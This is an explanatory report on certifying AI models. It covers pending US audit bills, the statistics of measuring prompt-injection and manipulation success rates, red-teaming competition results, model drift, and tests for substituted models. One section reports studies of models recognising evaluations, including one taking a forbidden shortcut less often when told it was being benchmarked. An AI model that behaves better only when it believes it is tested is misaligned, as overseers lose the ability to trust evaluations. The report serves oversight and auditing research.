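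Two more proposals followed within a few days of each other. Senator Adam Schiff had written in September that putting truly independent monitors inside AI companies was one of the most promising ideas he had heard (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). On December 3 he introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who had published an outline in November, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, even internal.

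*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three current bills. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would examine the model | Control over release | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | IVOs licensed by CAISI | Attorneys general could ask a court to block a model | Discussion draft from June; source of the FRONTIER Act |
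| FRONTIER Act | IVOs | Government could block dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards | Introduced in July, since revised |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Developer would need approval before release | Introduced December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary could block a model | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

Only the SAFE AI Act would clearly take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Under the Great American AI Act draft, the developer would have chosen and hired a licensed IVO, much as a listed company picks its accountants. Licensing can remove the worst auditors from the market, but developers can still shop among the rest.

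Government evaluators would work alongside company staff, so Chiodo's worry about friendships applies to them as well. The government would also have to find these evaluators while AI companies compete for the same people. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators might not start until the middle of 2028.

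These bills mainly address the most advanced models and the most serious risks. They would give little direct help to a telephone company that wants to know how often its customer-service model leaks.

### Why others would wait

Objections to certifying now come partly from companies that would have to pay for audits. In their letter against AB 1405, the trade associations listed what they thought an auditing profession needs before anyone relies on it: legal and reputational consequences for auditors' misconduct or negligence, a duty to keep business secrets, and clear standards by which courts, shareholders and the public can judge an audit report. They wrote that AI auditing has no comprehensive standards of this kind and lacks the resources for audits this complex.

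The telephone company would share this complaint, though a company that dislikes audits could also use it to delay them by asking for better auditors first. If a certifier reports a leak rate of 0.4 in 1,000 and the true rate is 4 in 1,000, the telephone company has no agreed standard for showing that the certifier was negligent rather than unlucky.

The California Chamber of Commerce added that standards bodies normally bring together thousands of specialists over many years. It also worried that standards the state calls voluntary would become binding in practice, without the public comment and judicial review that regulations go through. Congress may not soon resolve TechNet's concern about incompatible state rules. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have set a uniform national standard, but none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

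This argument was already under way before these bills, when the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, collected views on AI accountability. The research group GovAI recommended requiring audits of foundation models before and after deployment. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* records that HRPA, an employers' group, by contrast wanted no mandatory third-party audits in hiring and employment "at this time."

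Cost is another reason to wait, at least for small developers. The cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe costs about $300,000, which is a tenth of annual revenue for a developer with $3 million in revenue and 0.006% for one with $5 billion.

The FRONTIER Act deals with this by exempting small developers. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the July version required an annual audit only from developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. It required a licensed IVO only above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, which would cover roughly five companies. The exemption removes the legal burden, but if large customers come to expect a certificate, as they came to expect SOC 2, a small developer will have to buy one or lose sales, even if its model leaks less than its competitors' do.

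### When a weak certificate is worse than none

A weak certificate can do harm if it makes a buyer less careful. Suppose the customer-service model leaks a record in 5 of every 1,000 attempts, or 100 times in a year with 20,000 attempts. Without a certificate, the telephone company might be nervous enough to add its own identity check, which would stop 90 of those leaks. With a certificate that wrongly puts the rate below 1 in 1,000, the company might decide that the check isn't worth the inconvenience to subscribers. All 100 records would then leak, including the 90 that the check would have protected.

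How much harm a bad certificate does depends on the buyer. A telephone company that keeps its identity check regardless of the certificate loses only the price of the audit. A company that would never have added a check is no worse off with a bad certificate, and may be better off if the developer fixed something because it expected an audit.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) takes this danger seriously but doesn't conclude that everyone should wait. The center, a digital rights nonprofit, sees real advantages in outside assessment, including fewer conflicts of interest and a wider range of expertise. But it warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. A 2021 New York City law, for instance, required audits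 of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

The telephone company can use these warnings to judge any certificate it is offered. An audit can leave out subscribers' records entirely, and if the developer can cite that audit in court, as SB 813 allows, it could help the developer defend itself against subscribers whose records leaked.

A companion piece, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), describes assessment as an unsolved technical problem as well as a policy problem. It is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to, and hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system. Even an honest auditor, chosen by lottery and paid from public funds, could therefore report a meaningless number. These technical problems are the best argument for waiting,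 because better rules about fees and licenses would not solve them.

### Learning by certifying

People who want accreditation now and people who would wait often agree that the tests are inadequate, but they disagree about what to do in the meantime. The Washington Examiner op-ed argues that the government should license private verifiers instead of paying CAISI to run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet." On this view, someone has to invent them, and auditors with paying clients have a reason to do so.

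Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act on similar grounds. Licensed IVOs would judge whether each very large developer had a framework that would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if followed, and they could change their methods as the models changed. Congress would not write detailed technical standards into the law, where they would soon be out of date.

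Anthropic made the general case in 2024, before it supported mandatory testing. It wrote that nobody yet knew what standards would be appropriate, and that the way to find out was to "prototype such a regime and generate evidence about it." The accountants' certification based on AIUC-1 is a small example of such a prototype. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the certification's two sponsors call it the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. Buyers and auditors will now find out where the standard is unclear, whether or not it is a good one.

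But certifiers only learn from experience if they discover their mistakes. Somebody usually notices when a kettle catches fire, but when someone tricks a model into revealing a subscriber's address, the attacker has no reason to report it and the subscriber may never know. An auditor could issue wrong certificates for years while every client stayed satisfied. Accreditation would have to include incident reporting, and someone would have to compare the reports with the certificates.

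This kind of learning should also work better for the telephone company than for the risks that most worry Congress. If a model leaks twenty records a year, auditors have twenty chances to see what they missed. Auditors who certify that a model won't help anyone build a biological weapon will hopefully never get that feedback, and they can't safely wait for it.

### What each camp expects to happen

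Much of this disagreement is about checkable facts. Suppose a developer picks one auditor for its model and a clearinghouse assigns another, with the same access and budget. People who want public choice expect the assigned auditor to find noticeably more problems. Supporters of private auditors expect the two reports to be similar, as long as an accreditor oversees both. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested something close to this.

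People who would wait expect that if five competent laboratories tested the customer-service model separately, some would put its leak rate well above 1 in 1,000 and others well below. Those who favor accreditation now might concede this for the first round, but they expect the results to converge as the laboratories compare methods. If the results still varied as widely after three years of issuing certificates, that would be strong evidence against their view.

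The camps also disagree about whether governments can hire enough specialists. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act are counting on it, while Brundage and colleagues expect most governments to struggle.

The White House accord may provide some evidence. The six companies have agreed to choose their own external auditors by the end of December 2026, which is the arrangement that advocates of public choice distrust most. The case for a clearinghouse will look weaker if those auditors publish serious criticisms and keep their contracts, and stronger if the reports are vague or the companies quietly replace the critical auditors. This could take a long time to find out because, as Stan points out, the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

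## Can resistance to manipulation be measured well enough to certify?

The developer claims that the customer-service model leaks less than once per 1,000 manipulation attempts. To check this, an auditor has to attack the model and count the leaks. The arithmetic is fairly simple, but it depends on assumptions that don't hold for real attackers.

### How many attempts a tester needs

Assume for now that the model leaks with the same probability p on every attempt, regardless of earlier results. The chance of making n attempts without a leak is then (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.001, the chance of seeing no leaks in 3,000 attempts is about 5%. A tester who sees no leaks in 3,000 attempts can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the leak rate after a test with no leaks is 3 divided by the number of attempts.

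A certifier who follows this rule will still pass about one in twenty of the models that leak at exactly 1 in 1,000. A developer who had such a model tested at ten laboratories would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one pass, and could publish only that result. The certifier therefore needs to know about every test, including the failures.

Good models will also often fail under this rule. A model that leaks once in 2,000 attempts easily meets the claim, but it would get through 3,000 attempts without a leak only 22% of the time. A larger test can allow for a few leaks. The laboratory that got four leaks in 10,000 attempts can put the upper limit on the leak rate at about 0.092%, which just meets the claim. With a fifth leak, the limit would be 0.105% and the model would fail.

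Published tests are often too small to support a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks succeed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test in which an automated attacker tried to hijack the model while it operated a computer. Two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.07%, but the upper limit on the true rate is about 0.22%. In a browser test with the strongest safeguards switched on, none of 1,100 attempts succeeded, which supports only a rate below about 0.27%.

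At rates this low, the grader's mistakes matter too. If an automated grader wrongly counts 1 harmless reply in 1,000 as a leak, a model that never leaks will seem to leak at exactly the limit. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which covers hundreds of thousands of attempts against two Anthropic models, had every apparent success judged a second time. The second check removes false alarms but can't find leaks the first grader missed.

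### What an attacker can do with a thousand tries

Suppose the certifier is right and the model leaks a record in 1 of every 1,000 attempts (p = 0.001). Someone who makes k independent attempts gets at least one record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is about 1% for ten attempts, 9.5% for a hundred and 63% for a thousand. A million hostile attempts, by one person or many, would produce about 1,000 leaks.

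The telephone company has reason to care about both the total number of leaks and the odds for a single attacker. A man looking for his former wife's new address wants one particular record and may try all week. To keep his chance below 5% over 1,000 attempts, the model would have to leak less than once in about 20,000 attempts, and a tester would need around 58,000 attempts without a leak to show that it does.

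It would be much easier to stop an attacker from trying 1,000 times. If the company locks callers out after ten failed conversations, he has about a 1% chance of succeeding against the same model. A certificate should therefore specify an attempt budget, the number of tries per attacker that the claim covers, and the buyer has to enforce it. A lockout does little to reduce the total number of records leaked, though, because 20,000 people with one try each would still get about twenty.

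Measured resistance depends on how many attempts an attacker gets and on the setting. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong attack on that model, since superseded, succeeded 4.7% of the time within one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface without safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

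### What large competitions found

Both of those articles concern prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. The largest public tests come from competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing, with support from government institutes and the developers themselves.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition held in March and April 2025 to attack AI agents. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Attempts to extract confidential information, the category closest to the telephone company's problem, succeeded in 17.1% of sessions overall and in 7.8% when the attacker only chatted with the model. The lower rate is still 78 times the developer's limit of 0.1%.

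*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so attackers did not seem to be running out of ideas.

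Newer models do better than these. On a later benchmark built from attacks in Gray Swan's competitions, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 failed 0.1% of the time in one attempt and 1.0% of the time within fifteen attempts. The best model from another developer failed 9.2% of the time within fifteen.

A certificate also has to define an attempt, because the measured success rate depends on the definition. In the 2026 competition, participants could try an attack privately, watch the model's response, and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. Dziemian and colleagues divided the successes by all the tries, which gives an overall rate of 3.2%. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions instead would have given 12.8%. In most scenarios, an attack also counted as a success only if the model's final answer concealed it from the user, although a subscriber whose address gets out is harmed either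 way.

### Why the arithmetic is too optimistic

Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate after a hundred would have been about 99%, so assuming independence overstated the attacker's chance of success in this case. Failures probably cluster, with attacks succeeding easily in some situations and hardly ever in others.

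But clustering also weakens the tester's evidence. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 scripts thirty times each and sees no leak in 3,000 attempts. If each script tends to work either nearly always or never, the laboratory has in effect run only 100 tests. The upper limit on the share of scripts that work is then closer to 3% than to 0.1%, and a single missed script could do a lot of damage. In the 2026 competition, one group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

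Attackers also learn from their failures, and a long conversation gives them more chances to learn. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants knew more about the system than most real attackers would. But each attacker got only one turn, so the competition couldn't measure what happens when an attacker adjusts to the model's replies over forty messages.

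Counting attackers instead of attempts solves part of this problem. A laboratory could recruit 500 testers, let each hold up to twenty conversations with the model, and count how many obtained a record. Each tester's conversations wouldn't need to be independent of one another, as long as the testers didn't share what they learned. If four of the 500 succeeded, the upper limit would be about 1.8% of attackers. For comparison, a leak rate of 1 in 1,000 would give an attacker with twenty independent tries about a 2% chance of obtaining a record.

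The result would still apply only to attackers like the 500 testers. Laboratories mostly use attacks that somebody has already discovered, and Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Its own results with Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, are an example. Gray Swan made a stronger version of Shade by training it for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios as before, with 200 attempts at each.

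| Model, without extra safeguards | Attempts that succeeded, earlier Shade | Attempts that succeeded, stronger Shade |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |

Each percentage comes from about 8,000 attempts, so chance explains very little of the difference. A certifier using the earlier tool would have measured Opus 5's failure rate against that tool quite precisely, but the rate against the stronger attacker was more than thirty times higher. The certifier would also have ranked Opus 5 above Fable 5.1, and the stronger attacker reversed that order. Anthropic considers this a stress test rather than a forecast, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test. With an extra filter for injected instructions, the rates fell to 18.21% for Opus 5 and 12.80% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's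 *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that this model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it covers.

In the Fable 5.1 test, about 64% of requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8, which takes over when a safety filter flags a request as possible hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so all the successes came through Opus 4.8. A certificate for "Fable 5.1" would have mostly described another model's answers, so certifiers need to name the whole configuration, including any fallback model.

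### Models that recognize a test

Everything so far assumes that the model treats a tester like any other user, which is becoming less certain. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large developers did better than its predecessors.

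Models can spot a test when asked to, but that doesn't show that they think about it unprompted or act on it. There is some evidence that they do think about it unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a measurement that found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai.

It is harder to establish whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a sentence to a task's instructions telling the newest models that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. With that sentence, the rate at which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single environment, and peralice calls it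 very tentative.

Other results are mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. But the study found that such mentions had no systematic influence on outcomes, and in one episode a model noted that it was probably in a simulated test and still carried out the unsafe instruction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. Li and colleagues point out that a model might even behave worse during a test if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

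Reading a model's written reasoning can't rule out that it recognized a test, because models can do so without mentioning it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats visible mentions as a lower bound on how often models recognize tests. Krywko describes an August 2026 study by the nonprofit lab Transluce, which gave models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. The differences in behavior were small on average, but the models were more cautious with people who appeared to work at AI labs. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones no longer did.

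Anthropic instead looks inside the model for signs that it recognizes the test. It found that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice the model made, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for publishing little about how much those choices changed, or in which direction. Without that information, a certifier can't correct the test result. At least one outside evaluator has refused to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

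The correction could be large. Suppose the customer-service model recognizes 90% of test conversations as tests and never leaks in those, but never mistakes a real caller's attempt to trick it for a test. The four leaks in 10,000 attempts then came from the 1,000 conversations it didn't recognize, so the real rate is 4 in 1,000, four times the limit. This is a pessimistic example, and nobody has shown that any product behaves this way. But a test ten times bigger wouldn't reveal the problem, because the error would stay the same size.

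Certifiers have a few ways to reduce the risk that a model behaves differently because it recognizes a test. They can suppress the internal signals associated with recognizing a test and see whether the model's behavior changes. This requires access to the model's internals, which auditors get only at the higher assurance levels. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need to sample the model when it doesn't think they are looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling random interactions doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems.

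The telephone company could avoid Steinhardt's objection by adding fake subscribers to its live system and letting testers try to steal their records. The model would be running in its real setting, and the testers could try new attacks without endangering anyone's data. Nobody could safely run an equally realistic test of whether a model helps people build weapons.

### What a safe's rating promises

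Certification is still possible, because a certifier doesn't have to promise that nobody will ever break in. In the United States, a TL-15 rating from the testing company UL means that testers attacked a safe's door with a specified range of hand and power tools and failed to get in within 15 minutes of working time. A TL-30 rating requires the door to hold for 30 minutes against a wider range of tools. A jeweler can use these ratings by comparing them with how long her guards take to arrive.

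For a model, the tools would correspond to a class of attacker and the minutes to a limit on attempts. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes a similar audit procedure, TRACE, for models that may recognize when they are being tested. TRACE produces a restricted claim instead of a score.

The comparison with safes has limits. A burglar has to buy a better drill and carry it to each safe, while a wording that defeats a model can be reused for free. Safe-cutting tools also improve slowly enough that a rating stays useful for years, whereas Gray Swan's stronger attacker made the earlier results for Opus 5 obsolete without any change to the model. An attacker class for AI therefore needs a date and, for automated attackers, a version number.

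A certifier whose test had 500 testers and four successes could defend the wording in the middle column below, but no amount of testing would justify the wording in the right column.

| What the claim must settle | Wording a test can support | Wording no test can support |
|---|---|---|
| System | This version, with the listed prompt, filters, tools and fallback models | "Our model" |
| Attacker | People with at least a year of red-teaming experience, using the public chat interface and the attack tools listed, as of March 2026 | "Any attacker" |
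| Attempt budget | Up to 20 conversations each, of at most 50 messages | No limit |
| Failure | Revealing any listed item, such as an address or call history, to someone who isn't the account holder | "Misuse of data" |
| Result | 4 of 500 testers succeeded; at 95% confidence, fewer than 2% of such attackers would | "Cannot be manipulated" |
| Period | As tested in March 2026 | "Now and in the future" |

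The developer's actual sentence falls between the two columns. Unlike many claims, it includes a number, but it doesn't specify an attacker class or attempt budget, and it covers twelve months instead of a single date. A careful certifier would decline to certify it as written and offer to certify the narrower claim instead.

The developer may not like the narrower claim, since "fewer than 2% of attackers" sounds worse than "fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts", even though the two are nearly equivalent over twenty independent tries. To use the claim, the telephone company would need to lock callers out after twenty conversations and check its logs to see whether its attackers resemble the testers. If the attackers are mostly bored teenagers, the certificate probably understates how safe the model is. If an organized gang is sharing scripts that work, the certificate doesn't cover its attacks,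 and the company should keep its own identity check.

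## Does the certificate still describe the deployed model?

A careful certificate issued in March names one version of the customer-service model, along with its prompt, filters, tools and fallback models. The telephone company will still be relying on it in September. By then the developer may have changed several of these parts, often for good reasons, and the company may have changed others itself. Unless the company finds out what changed, it can't tell whether the March result applies to the model its subscribers are talking to.

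### What can change after the test

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes to a deployed model into three layers. The model layer is the weights. The system layer includes prompts, filters, tools, routing (the rules that decide which model answers which request) and the computing power spent on each answer. The surface layer covers differences between the developer's own chatbot and the API, through which other companies' software uses the model.

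| What changes | What might happen to the customer-service model | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training makes it more eager to please, including with impostors | Developer |
| System prompt | An instruction to finish calls faster leads it to skip identity questions | Developer or telephone company |
| Filters | A looser filter stops blocking honest callers and also lets some impostors through | Developer |
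| Routing | A cheaper model answers some calls at busy hours | Developer or reseller |
| Tools | It gains access to the billing database | Telephone company |
| Reasoning settings | It reasons for less time before answering, to save money | Developer or telephone company |
| Customer fine-tuning | It learns bad habits from old call transcripts | Telephone company |

The telephone company can make several of these changes without telling the developer, so even a scrupulous developer can't promise that the whole service will stay as the certifier found it.

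Configuration drift, one of the abstraction errors that Brundage and colleagues describe, means treating a test of one configuration as evidence about another. A developer may apply new routing rules only to some users or at certain times of day, so a certifier and a telephone company could be using different systems on the same afternoon.

Another problem is portfolio blindness, in which an auditor tests only the best-behaved of a developer's many products. The untested products may include partner previews and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product.

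Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Suppose the model never reads out an address, and a separate tool only checks whether a given address matches the account. An impostor could have the model try one address after another until one matches. Conversely, strong controls can make a model with worrying tendencies fairly safe. A certifier therefore has to test the assembled service, and the certificate may no longer describe that service once any part is replaced.

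### The same name for a different system

A model's configuration can change while its public name stays the same. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that the name didn't change, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied. They call a safety claim "bound" if later readers can reliably work out which configuration it was about, and "unbound" if they can't. An unbound claim may be true of some system, but a buyer can't tell which one.

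Ristea and Mavroudis then checked whether OpenAI's own labels could tie a claim to a specific model. One of OpenAI's older interfaces returns a code with each answer, and OpenAI says this code identifies the backend that produced the answer. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six model names, from the same account and with the same settings. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 18.8% of a name's answers. The codes also varied for names that include a date, which are supposed to refer to fixed versions.

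This doesn't show that the models behaved differently, because the code may change when only the hardware or serving software does. But a certifier can't use the code as a seal, because if it changes constantly while the model behaves the same, nobody will notice when a change does reflect different behavior.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured behavior instead. Models played a venture investor and decided how much to invest in a startup, while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran the test in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total. By the second round, two of the four original models had been retired and another was no longer available through the same service. Only a dated version of GPT-4.1 was still available under its original name.

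That model's biases had changed somewhat. In 2025 it gave founders from elite universities 0.47 standard deviations more money, and a year later 0.37. Its preference for French names over white American ones fell from 0.30 to zero. A joint test of nine effects found a change (p = 0.005), but no single effect changed significantly under the strictest analysis. Most of the effects changed much less between two runs five weeks apart than they had over the year, so ordinary randomness probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

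Facchini distinguishes version drift, in which a provider changes how it serves the same model, from product drift, in which it replaces or removes the model. Facchini couldn't tell from the answers alone which had happened to GPT-4.1.

Changes to a product can make an old audit misleading even when the problem persists. DeepSeek's older model favored elite founders mainly by giving them larger sums, while its successor did so mainly by funding them more often. The gap in funding rates rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the gap in the amounts that funded founders received fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who kept checking only the amounts would have thought the bias was disappearing. Facchini tested the two models a year apart, so some of the difference may have come from changes in how DeepSeek's host served them.

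The study measured bias, and nobody has run the same experiment on leaks. Still, every model favored elite founders, but the size and form of the preference varied between models. The kinds of trick that worked on the old customer-service model may well work on a new version, but the telephone company shouldn't assume that the new version still leaks 4 times in 10,000.

The company also can't count on much warning. The providers whose documents Facchini examined promised between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring a model, so none of them promised enough notice to cover a twelve-month claim. In both cases that Facchini could check, the provider gave less notice than it had promised.

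Abraham and Bucknall scored nine AI developers and seven companies that host models on what buyers can learn from their public documents. Seven of the developers publish numerical safety results, but only Anthropic identified the tested version precisely enough for an outsider to query it, and its report included some results from other versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in the safety report. Eight keep public release notes, but only two flag changes that affect safety. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over nineteen months, though it documented them.

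One person did the scoring and a co-author checked it, and the scores cover only public disclosure. A developer with a low score may keep excellent private records that an auditor with inside access could use. Better public identification is possible, since the hosting company Replicate already labels each deployment with a hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if they do. Six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or competing uses, which may discourage outsiders from checking for themselves.

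### A change that reasoning hid

Once the telephone company knows that something has changed, it still has to find out whether the change matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, by Jerry Kaplan of Stanford, shows how easily a test can miss a change that does. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers. He then asked the models whether they would take more resources, access or influence than a task required, which had nothing to do with medicine.

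To measure how much his results varied when nothing had changed, Kaplan first asked each model the same questions twice. The two results typically differed by about 3 percentage points in either direction, and the average difference was close to zero. He then compared each model with one fine-tuned only on correct medical answers, which separated the effect of the harmful answers from the effect of fine-tuning.

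One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. The table shows how much less often it declined the extra resources after harmful training.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | 5 points |
| 50% | 1 point | 15 points |
| 75% | 1 point | 30 points |
| 90% | 9 points | 36 points |
| 100% | 12 points | 43 points |

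With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers seemed unaffected on a test that could reliably detect a fall of about 3 points. The same weights did 30 points worse with reasoning off. Readings of the model's internal activity also shifted steadily as the share of harmful answers grew. A certifier who tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed both changes, and a telephone company that later switched reasoning off to save money would have exposed the drop in performance.

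Kaplan used small models and deliberately bad training data, so these figures don't predict what fine-tuning on call transcripts would do to a large commercial model. But testing with reasoning both on and off, as he recommends, is an easy precaution. His test would also be too coarse for the leak claim. If the leak rate rose from 0.04% to 1%, 25 times as many subscriber records would leak, but the rate would have risen by less than one percentage point.

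### Checking from outside which model answers

Suppose the telephone company buys the certified model through a reseller, which could save money by sending some calls to a cheaper model. A tester can check for this with a hypothesis test, where the null hypothesis is that every answer comes from the certified model and the alternative is that some come from another model. A false alarm means accusing an honest reseller, and the test's power is the probability of catching a dishonest one.

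*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a reseller is serving the model it claims to, for models whose weights are public. The tester sends 200 ordinary prompts and uses a local copy of the claimed model to score how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. An honest reseller may use unusual settings, which tend to make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising together, so the tester adjusts the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, until the batch as a whole looks typical. A substitute model leaves a few answers that are still very surprising after this adjustment, and the tester counts them. In the main experiments, the reseller failed if the count exceeded a threshold of five to eight, depending on the model and settings.

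The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 ordinary honest services. When a cheaper model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test detected the substitution 33% to 100% of the time in the four main comparisons. Sending 400 prompts instead of 200 raised the lowest detection rate from 33% to 62%. Each test cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes on a graphics processor.

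The test has two weaknesses that matter to the telephone company. In one setup, it almost never detected that an older release of the same model had replaced the new one, even when the old release produced a quarter of the answers. It also flagged a service that openly added its own system prompt in 79% of tests with short answers and 99% with longer ones. Repeating the test also makes false alarms more likely. If an honest reseller has a 5% chance of failing each test, it has about a 46% chance of failing at least one of twelve monthly tests.

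Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, explain why honest changes cause so many false alarms. They tested coding assistants, whose providers may legitimately switch reasoning on or off, edit the system prompt, or run the weights at lower numerical precision. When they compared honest services running Qwen3.5-27B with only the model's default setup, they wrongly flagged 68.6% of them. In their experiments with open models, collecting four times as much evidence raised the average false-alarm rate from about 24% to 37%. An honest model answers differently with reasoning off than with it on, and a larger test is more likely to detect that difference.

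Tolerating larger differences doesn't work either. Some authorized changes altered the model's behavior more than some real substitutions did, and one of those substitutions was a version with its refusals removed. A test lenient enough to pass every honest service would therefore also pass that version.

Lu and colleagues instead list every setup the provider may use in a "deployment contract". They measure the genuine model in each setup and reject the provider's claim only if no single setup explains all the evidence. For Qwen3.5-27B, this reduced the rate of false accusations from 68.6% to 1.4%. The method detected nearly all the substitutes but missed some that blended the claimed model with its predecessor.

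Lu and colleagues count a model with reasoning switched off as the same model, which is reasonable for a customer worried about paying for the wrong one. Kaplan's results suggest that the model may not be equally safe with reasoning off, so a safety certificate needs a stricter list of setups. The certifier should list only those it has tested for leaks.

If the weights are secret, the tester has to collect reference answers from the developer's own service. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) do this with obscure factual questions, many of which a model gets wrong in the same way every time. Once they had the reference answers, one check of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. In a field study, they flagged 7 of 28 reseller services. They reported no false alarms in 30 trials under varied settings, but Lu and colleagues found that the same method wrongly flagged an honest service in 67.5%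 of tests under one reasoning preset. The two teams ran different experiments, so both results may be right, but the telephone company shouldn't cancel a contract over one alarm.

These methods are better at catching changes made by a reseller than changes made by the developer. If the developer changes its own model, fresh reference answers also come from the changed model, so the comparison doesn't reveal the change. To detect it, the certifier would need to store a large set of answers on the day of the test, keep the questions secret, and compare later answers with the stored ones.

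### Replacing trust with proof

Outside testing can establish only a probability that the deployed model is the certified one. A provider that recognizes the test questions can send them to the certified model and everything else to a cheaper one. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that outside testing can catch accidental changes but can't prove the models are the same if the provider is determined to hide a change.

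People who favor cryptographic proof think an ordinary certificate makes buyers trust too many people. A buyer has to believe that the auditor tested the right model, ran the agreed tests and reported the true score, and that the developer deployed that same model. Secure hardware could check all of this automatically. The developer could keep its weights private, and it would be harder to train a model to pass because the auditor wouldn't have to show the developer its questions.

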